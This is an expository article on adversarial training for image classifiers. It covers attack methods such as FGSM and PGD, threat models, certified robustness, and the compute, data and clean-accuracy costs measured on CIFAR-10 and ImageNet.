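# Adversarial training for vision models: what it costs and what it can guarantee

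## What adversarial training is and what a claim of robustness must specify

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier combines these numbers with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a score for every possible label, and returns the label with the highest score. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the classifier on labelled images and measuring its mistakes with a quantity called the loss, which is large when the correct label scores badly. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient, a list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight, gives that direction.

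A classifier that is accurate on new photographs can still fail on photographs that someone has altered slightly on purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a label of their choosing. With changes that a person can hardly see, they got AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced simple classifiers to 0% accuracy, whereas random noise with a typical size of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, left accuracy at 51%.

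Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At every training step, the trainer alters images to fool the current classifier, then updates the weights so that the classifier labels the altered images correctly. Ordinary training gives essentially no protection. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its accuracy falls to 0.00% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range.

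### Why tiny changes add up

The effect already appears in the simplest classifier there is. Take an image x, a list of n numbers, and give it the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. Suppose the score is positive and an attacker may change each xᵢ by at most ε. Each term wᵢxᵢ can then fall by at most ε|wᵢ|, and it falls by exactly that much when the attacker moves xᵢ by ε against the sign of wᵢ. Doing this to every value at once lowers the score by

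ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁ for short,

and no allowed change can lower it further.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing one value by ε in the direction that lowers the score lowers it by only about 0.0003, but doing this to all 3,072 values lowers it by 0.96. If the sign of each change is instead chosen at random with equal odds, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017, which is about 55 times less.

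Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make the general point in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the damage grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even if no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error to 99%.

The label flips once the total drop exceeds the size of the original score, which happens when ε exceeds |w·x| / ‖w‖₁. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a perturbation that changes every value by exactly twice this threshold, which turns the score w·x into −w·x.

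Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness. This is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly non-linear even very near an image, and more so along the attack direction than along random directions. The linear case therefore shows how having many pixels makes the attack possible, but it leaves open why deep networks in particular are so easy to fool.

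### The objective and the two standard attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea cheap enough to use routinely. They trained on clean and attacked images in equal parts and cut one network's error on their attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the procedure the form that the field still uses:

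min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for the average over images. S, the perturbation set, contains the changes the attacker may make. It usually consists of every δ whose largest entry in absolute value is at most ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and called an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make the average of these worst losses small. If S contains only the zero change, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

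For the linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, the drop of ε‖w‖₁ worked out above. A deep network has no such formula, so the trainer has to search for a harmful change and use whatever the search finds, which causes much of the trouble with adversarial training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, searches with a single step:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values of x, keeping the weights fixed.
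2. Set x′ = x + ε·sign(g), where sign(g) keeps only the plus or minus of each entry.
3. Clip any value of x′ that has left the range 0 to 1.

FGSM finds the true worst case on a linear classifier, but on a deep network it finds the worst case for a linear approximation to the loss, which may be inaccurate at a distance ε from the input.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks again after each one:

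1. Start from x plus a random change inside S.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point and move by α·sign(g), where α is a step size smaller than ε.
3. Project back into S: reset any value that lies more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and clip to the range 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and return the final point.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 inside a radius of 8/255. Together the steps could cover 14/255, enough to cross most of the set. They then updated the weights with the gradient at the attacked image, as if it were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, as they acknowledged, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in their training runs.

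### Datasets, radii and two kinds of accuracy

Nearly all the evidence on adversarial training comes from a few public image collections, each with a customary radius.

| Dataset | Contents | Values per image | Usual ℓ∞ radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 784 | 0.3, sometimes 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 8/255, sometimes 2/255 |
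| ImageNet | Larger colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 150,528 at 224 × 224 pixels | 4/255 |

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 10,000 of them reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The smaller radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear mostly in research on proofs of robustness, such as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). MNIST allows a much larger radius because almost all its pixels are either ink or blank paper.

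These radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, kept the values that earlier work had settled on, which are meant to be small enough that the true label never changes. The radius does have a hard upper limit, since an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out. Early ImageNet work used 16/256, about four times today's radius, while the models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD at 4/255, so accuracies from different papers can be compared only if they were measured at the same radius.

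Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it labels correctly under every change in S. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore report accuracy under a named attack, and the result depends on which attack they use. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a radius of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. RobustBench later measured it at 44.04% at the same radius with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test.

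Robustness has improved since then but remains limited. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models at that radius, and the most robust reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness must specify more than a radius. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say every defence should come with a threat model covering the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one, such as "harmless" for a malicious file. The capabilities are the set of allowed perturbations, while knowledge is harder to specify.

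A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, so FGSM and PGD apply directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has two main options. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model and sends them to the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) calls the attacker's model the surrogate and the target the victim. Transfer attacks work because, as Szegedy and colleagues found, networks with different designs, or with entirely separate training images, often fail on the same altered inputs. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target and adjusts them based on its answers. Attackers who see only the model's final label need many more queries than those who see its scores. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds the term "gray-box" for the range between white-box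 and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on which network is used to compute the attack. Against seven-step PGD, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate when the attack was computed on the network itself, 64.2% when it was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Reporting only the last figure would make the defence look almost perfect.

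Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since methods rarely stay secret for long. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack on the same perturbation set, because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. In tests, however, a model can score higher against a white-box attack than against a black-box one. If its gradients do not point towards its adversarial examples, a condition called gradient masking, PGD may fail where an adversarial image transferred from another model succeeds.

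### Three meanings of "unseen attack"

Papers often say that a defence holds up against "unseen attacks". The phrase can refer to at least three situations, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

An unseen attack can be a transfer attack that uses the same perturbation set as in training but computes the changes on a network the trainer never used. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by training on attacks from several fixed networks and attacking from others they had held back. A good result depends on the held-back networks producing changes that resemble the ones in training.

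It can also mean a new search method within the same perturbation set, such as more steps, a different loss, or a query attack that needs no gradients. If training had solved the inner maximization, a new search would be harmless because the loss would be small at every point of S. But when Mądry and colleagues increased the attack from seven steps to twenty, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%, so the shorter attack had missed some harmful perturbations. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

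The remaining meaning is a new perturbation type, a change that lies outside S, such as a larger ε, a rotation, a colour shift, or a change measured in a different norm. The training objective does not constrain the model's behaviour under such changes. Even sets that look alike can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ∞ set with a limit of 8/255 nor the ℓ2 set, which customarily limits the Euclidean length of the change to 0.5, contains the other. Moving all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while putting the whole 0.5 into one value moves it by about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

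*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) handles an unknown ε by choosing the radius at random during training. This helps with attack strength, but every perturbation must still come from the chosen family of sets. A norm ball, for example, defines a threat model but does not fully describe which images look similar to people (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

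Carlini and colleagues conclude from this that critics can refute a robustness claim only with attacks that the claim covers. If a defence claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of length 1.5, an ℓ∞ attack of some other size does not refute the claim, though it may well show that the defence has little practical use.

### Failed attacks and proofs

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", a claim that no allowed change to an image succeeds as an attack. One successful attack shows that a model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack is inconclusive because a better search might still find an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the 45.8% measured for Mądry and colleagues' network could later fall to 44.04% with no change to the weights.

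Testing more random inputs is not enough to establish robustness. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion cases will pass a million random trials with a probability of more than 99.9%. A determined search for failures provides much stronger evidence, particularly when the attack is designed for the specific defence, but failing to find any does not prove that none exist.

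The other kind of support is a certificate, a proof that no change in the stated set alters the model's label for a given image. The share of test images that are both correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. The gap between these two figures can be wide because a proof method may fail on an image even when no change in the set alters its label.

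The word "guarantee" blurs the difference between definition and evidence. Mądry and colleagues use it to mean that a small value of the min-max objective would rule out every attack in S, which is true by definition. But they measured the loss only at the points PGD found, and they rely on experiments to extend that result to all of S. Similarly, NIST says that most defences in the wider field are used because they appear to work.

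A certificate proves robustness only for the images someone has checked and the set of perturbations it specifies. It gives no assurance about new photographs, which are the ones users care about.

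## Cost measurements: compute, data and accuracy given up

Each weight update changes which perturbations fool the model, so training has to search for new ones for every image in each batch. This search accounts for most of the computation. Robust training also needs many more images than ordinary training, and the resulting model makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

### Counting the passes

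Training on a batch of images takes a forward pass, which computes the scores and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes gradients from the loss back to the first layer. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per batch. A PGD attack with K steps computes K more gradients, so adversarial training needs K + 1 forward-backward passes per batch.

The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 391 batches of 128, with the last only partly full. Training for 100 epochs, or 100 runs through the whole set, therefore takes 39,100 weight updates. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per update. A ten-step attack adds ten more passes per update to find the perturbations, or 391,000 in all, which brings the total to 430,100.

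The factor of eleven overstates the extra arithmetic, because an attack pass is cheaper than a training pass. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in units of one forward pass. The backward pass of ordinary training costs about two units: at each layer it computes one gradient for the layer's inputs, which carries the signal further back, and another for the layer's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone, so it skips the weight gradients and its backward pass costs about one unit. Their full count for a ten-step attack looks like this:

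| Part of one training iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Forward pass on the clean images, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with one forward and one cheap backward pass | 20 |
| Forward passes on the clean and the attacked images, to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of images, with weight gradients | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary iteration takes 3 units, so the adversarial one takes 9 times as many. The count includes the clean images because Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss called TRADES, as do most of the strongest CIFAR-10 models. TRADES adds to the usual loss on the clean image a penalty, weighted by a number β, for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues' original recipe trains on the attacked image alone and would take 20 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times as many as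 an ordinary iteration.

The attack accounts for 21 of the 27 units, so methods that reduce compute mostly try to shorten it, in the extreme case to a single step. Defending against a second perturbation type usually requires running a second attack, which adds compute.

### Why robust training needs more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data* (2018) that adversarial training also needs more training images. Their example is simple enough to work through by hand.

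There are two classes, and each image has n values. The centre of the first class is a list c of +1s and −1s, and the centre of the second is −c. An image is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value. Here n is 10,000 and σ is 6, so the noise in each value is six times as large as the signal. In the general result, σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of n. The learner takes m labelled images, flips the sign of those from the second class, and averages them all to get a weight list w. It labels a new image x by the sign of w·x.

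With a single training image, w is c plus noise of size 6. A new first-class image scores about 10,000 on average, and the noise in that image gives the score a standard deviation of about 3,650. The average score is therefore about 2.7 standard deviations above zero, so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, with an error rate of about 0.3%.

An attacker with radius ε can lower a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights here are mostly noise, with an average absolute size of about 4.9, so ‖w‖₁ is about 48,500. An attack with ε = 0.5 therefore lowers a score of 10,000 by about 24,000, and the classifier mislabels nearly every image. Averaging 16 training images reduces the noise in the weights from 6 to 1.5. The same attack then lowers the score by about 7,300, and noise in a new image moves it by about 1,080, so the error under attack falls to about 0.6%.

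The noise in w averages out when the classifier scores clean images, but all of it adds to ‖w‖₁, and the attacker can exploit all of it. In general, the number of training images needed for robust accuracy grows like ε²√n in this example, while one image is still enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of ε²√n / log n images, so no other method can do much better.

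The theorem assumes Gaussian data, and photographs are not Gaussian, so it can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 requires. The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues found that a simple thresholding step removes the need for extra data in a second example, where values are only +1 and −1, closer to the black and white of MNIST.

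In real networks, the shortage of data also shows up as overfitting. An ordinary network usually keeps or even improves its accuracy on new images long after it has fitted its training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that under adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the trainer first reduces the size of the weight updates. It then declines while robust accuracy on the training images continues to climb. They saw this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures sorted into 100 classes), ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

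Stopping training when robust accuracy peaked improved robustness about as much as nearly all the algorithmic improvements published since Mądry and colleagues' paper. In the November 2020 version of RobustBench's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model has 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the original TRADES model has 53.08%, at a marginally smaller radius and with a narrower network. On the same page, WideResNet-70-16 models reached 57.14% with only CIFAR-10's own training images and 65.87% with extra ones.

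Since then, most of the extra images have come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of generated images while keeping training at 1,000 epochs. They used a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into small patches and computes how the patches relate to one another. Trained on CIFAR-10's images alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images for every real one, clean accuracy rose to 94.40% and accuracy under attack to 73.77%. Both runs used the same amount of compute, so the gain of about seventeen points in robust accuracy came from variety in the training images alone.

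### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

When a generator can supply training images, a trainer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between using a larger network and training on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues studied this choice with 238 training runs, which used more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total.

They trained eight WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets had 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and with rare exceptions each network saw each image once. To vary image quality, they used three generators and ran one of them with fewer and fewer denoising steps. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where 0 is perfect. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.54 for the worst. Every run used ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss at a radius of 8/255.

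They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images, borrowing its shape from research on language models:

L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. For perfect synthetic data, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For imperfect data with FID F, E is multiplied by (1 + F)^0.16 and B is divided by (1 + F)^0.28. Poor images therefore raise the loss that remains no matter how long training runs, and they shrink the part of the loss that more images can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula on four of the seven image sets, and it matched the losses on two sets they had held out. It failed on the worst images, for which they needed a more complicated version.

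Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times the compute.

The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a 79-million-weight network on more images, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then trained a larger model, WideResNet-94-16, with 366 million weights, on 500 million images. These were drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images, with one real image mixed in for every seven synthetic ones. The model reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, against a previous best robust accuracy of 71.07%. The formula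 for operations gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ for this run.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

The study's best-known conclusions extrapolate far beyond those runs. As N and D grow without limit, the fitted loss falls to E, which is 0.48 for perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies with a straight line fitted to their own models, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. At a loss of 0.48 it gives 89.8%, which is the plateau near 90%. They estimated that matching human accuracy, which they also put at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

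Both figures are extrapolations. Nobody can train on images with an FID of 0, and 10³⁰ operations is about 700 million times the size of their largest run. With images as good as their best generator's, the same constants give an accuracy ceiling of about 84%. The more complicated version of the formula has a loss floor of 0.52 for perfect data, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. A third fit, a plain power law, has no floor. At 10²⁵ operations, with one of the better generators, the three versions predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%.

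The extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) fits a straight line to similar published results and finds a gain of about 4.2 points of AutoAttack accuracy for each tenfold increase in training operations. If that line held, a model would reach 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred thousand times fewer than the saturating formula predicts. The line must bend eventually, because it would pass 100% soon afterwards, but the existing runs don't show where. Under either curve, scaling alone would take a very large amount of compute to reach robustness, because even 10²⁵ operations is about 7,000 times the largest of these runs.

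Bartoldson and colleagues found an independent reason to expect a ceiling by testing how well people classify attacked images. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images and later the clean versions, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. Assuming the people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's plateau.

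The figure of "about 10%" often quoted with the study by Bartoldson and colleagues is the average human error rate. They judged that fewer images, 727 or 7.3% of the test set, had actually lost their label. They counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the object look like a different one, such as a horse that most people took for a dog. The rest showed no clear object.

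The evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter the true label is strong, since anyone can look at the pictures. The exact percentage is much less certain. The three judges were all from the team that made the attack. Their accuracy was only about 25% higher on the clean versions than on the attacked ones, so they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered pictures, and part of the 10% error comes from small, blurry photographs. However, the attack was designed to fool a network, and perturbations designed to confuse people would presumably lower the human score further. Bartoldson and colleagues warn against reading 90.46% as a measure of human robustness.

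Leaderboard scores rely on the assumption that the customary radius is too small to change an image's correct label, but attacks on a strong model sometimes change it. When Bartoldson and colleagues dropped the 727 invalid images, their model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate of human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

### Later records on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues raised the record robust accuracy for adversarial training alone to 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, by replacing the WideResNet with a large vision transformer. They processed 10,000 epochs' worth of images, about as many as Bartoldson and colleagues, and also used ten-step attacks. In their smaller runs, a base-size transformer trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31%. Using a larger network raised that to 72.17%, and training the base-size one three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The large improvement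 came only from combining a larger network with longer training.

The reported training speed is 3.18 iterations per second, with 1,024 images per iteration, on a slice of Google's TPU v4 accelerators. A record on 50,000 thumbnail photographs takes 10,000 epochs, or about 43 hours at that speed, on a machine that few university groups can book.

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a step applied after adversarial training that suppresses small deviations of a network's internal values from their average. The step needs only one pass over the CIFAR-10 training set to collect the averages. Applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' model, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.68% to 93.63%.

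Stalder and colleagues put a filter in front of the network during both training and use. The filter adds random noise to the image, then smooths it repeatedly while preserving edges. They reported 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack with about 35% of the training operations of Bartoldson and colleagues' best run. Clean accuracy was 90.12%, more than three points below that of the model they compared it with.

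The 74.32% is too high, however, because an attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many random draws. Against the version of AutoAttack that does this, the model's accuracy was 73.00%, slightly below the 73.71% it was reported to beat. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that their filter causes some gradient masking, but the model kept part of its advantage against an attack that bypasses the noise. The model therefore does not appear to have set a record, although the saving in compute still looks real.

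### ImageNet and web-scale training

An ImageNet image at the usual size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and for years that limited adversarial training on ImageNet to modest networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that makes very large runs practical.

The method splits training into two stages. The first, much longer stage uses small images, 112 × 112 pixels or less, and a weak attack of one or two PGD steps. A vision transformer's compute depends on the number of patches, so halving the image's width and height cuts compute to about a quarter. The short second stage uses full-size images of 224 × 224 pixels and a three-step attack.

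Wang and colleagues tested each way of saving compute separately on a base-size transformer. Training on full-size images throughout gave 75.5% clean accuracy and 54.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. Training on small images and then fine-tuning on full-size ones gave 73.0% and 52.5% with a quarter of the compute. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled that stage's compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 39.3%.

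They used those savings to train a larger network on more data for longer. The first row of the table is the base-size model just described.

| Network | Training images beyond ImageNet | Images processed in stage one | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | none | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
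| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION, 400 million | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp, 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, the largest network was barely more robust than the middle-sized one, although training it took more than three times as much compute (rows two and three). Switching to a richer dataset helped even when the network processed the same number of images (rows two and four). This matches what Wu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, that a larger network helps only when it gets new images to learn from.

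The two largest datasets come from the web and have captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues therefore used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that maps images and sentences into a shared space. They trained the image network to keep an attacked image close to its own caption in that space.

Wang and colleagues' largest model has about a billion weights. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 was 71.0%, against 59.6% for the best earlier model, and its clean accuracy was 83.9%. It used about 12 times the compute of that earlier model, and they estimate that the same run with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken around 20 times more compute still. Their totals match a count of forward passes only, so they aren't comparable with the operation counts for CIFAR-10.

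Wang and colleagues also tested the model against types of attack it had not trained on. It kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks of size 75, compared with 56.2% and 33.8% for the best earlier ℓ∞-trained models.

Image size complicates the comparison. One of those earlier models scored 47.0% and 22.2% at 224 pixels, and its makers got the higher figures just by testing it at 320. The new model's last training stage used 336 pixels, close enough to 320 that size probably explains little of the remaining gain. The model still loses more than a third of its clean accuracy under an ℓ1 attack of this length. All three norms limit the same kind of change, small additions to pixel values, and the test did not include rotations or colour shifts.

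*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger run that trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start. It used two-step attacks on 5.12 billion small images, then three-step attacks on 512 million medium ones and four-step attacks on 128 million large ones. Measured in forward passes and adjusted for image size, the run used about three times as much compute as AdvXL's second-largest run. It took about a week on a TPU v4 slice twice the size of the one Wu and colleagues used.

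The resulting model correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet pictures and 60.0% of those attacked at 4/255. These figures are lower than AdvXL's, but the task was harder because the model had no training on ImageNet's labels and had to match each picture to a written class name.

Most people who want a robust CLIP fine-tune an existing model, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet took about 10 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for a base-size CLIP. The large version took about six days on four chips, nearly 60 times as many chip-hours. Using another AI model to prepare better captions for the training pictures took about ten days on two chips, almost as many chip-hours as the large training run.

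Adversarial fine-tuning can reduce accuracy much more on difficult images than on clean ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* tested two CLIP models fine-tuned this way, and both stayed within five points of the original CLIP on clean ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the original scored 70.8%, while the fine-tuned models scored 19.8% and 23.7%. The model trained adversarially from the start scored 46.1%.

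### Accuracy lost on unaltered images

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. Bunzel looked for this baseline for 186 models on the RobustBench leaderboard. For 90 models, he found a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design. He substituted a related design for another 94, and two had no usable match. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

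| Dataset and attack radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean AutoAttack accuracy | Gap, same or related design | Gap, same design only | Most robust model, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 75.13% / 44.78% |
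| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

The accuracy gap ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points, or from 4.0 to 14.0 if we count only exact matches. This restriction changes the CIFAR-100 gap most, because only 10 of its 38 models have an exact match. The gap is largest for datasets with many classes and few images per class, as we would expect if a lack of data limits robust training.

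*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) supports the ImageNet figure with a controlled comparison of three transformer designs, each trained both ordinarily and adversarially in the same project. Ordinary training gave 80% to 83% clean accuracy, about ten points more than adversarial training.

These averages cover everything since 2018, including many weak models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 entry, Bartoldson and colleagues' network after the MeanSparse step, has 93.6% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. It mislabels about 6.4% of unaltered pictures, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model, or about thirteen times as many.

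The leaderboard is also out of date. Its newest models date from 2024, and Bunzel's tables include neither Wu and colleagues' transformer nor AdvXL. On CIFAR-100, the transformer reaches 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is seven points higher than the top entry's, with almost the same robustness. AdvXL's largest model reaches 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, which matches the typical ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison.

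Robustness still comes with a loss of accuracy. AdvXL trained on more than a billion web images, and the best ordinary ImageNet model, which also trained on far more data than ImageNet itself, reaches 91.0%. Unequal data also affects the architecture-matched gaps. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models used extra images, while most of the ordinary networks they are matched with did not. With equal data, adversarial training would therefore probably reduce accuracy by more than 7.6 points for those models.

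Some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the choice of training settings. Wu and colleagues varied β, the weight that TRADES gives to agreement between clean and attacked outputs. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% without improving robust accuracy, which went from 71.22% to 70.69%. At 5, the best value for WideResNets, the transformer's clean accuracy was 93.39%, 1.8 points lower than at 2. Theorists have proved that a robust classifier must give up clean accuracy on some artificial datasets, but this 1.8-point loss came from using a setting that suited a different network.

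## Experiments of 2018: why training on single-step attacks misleads

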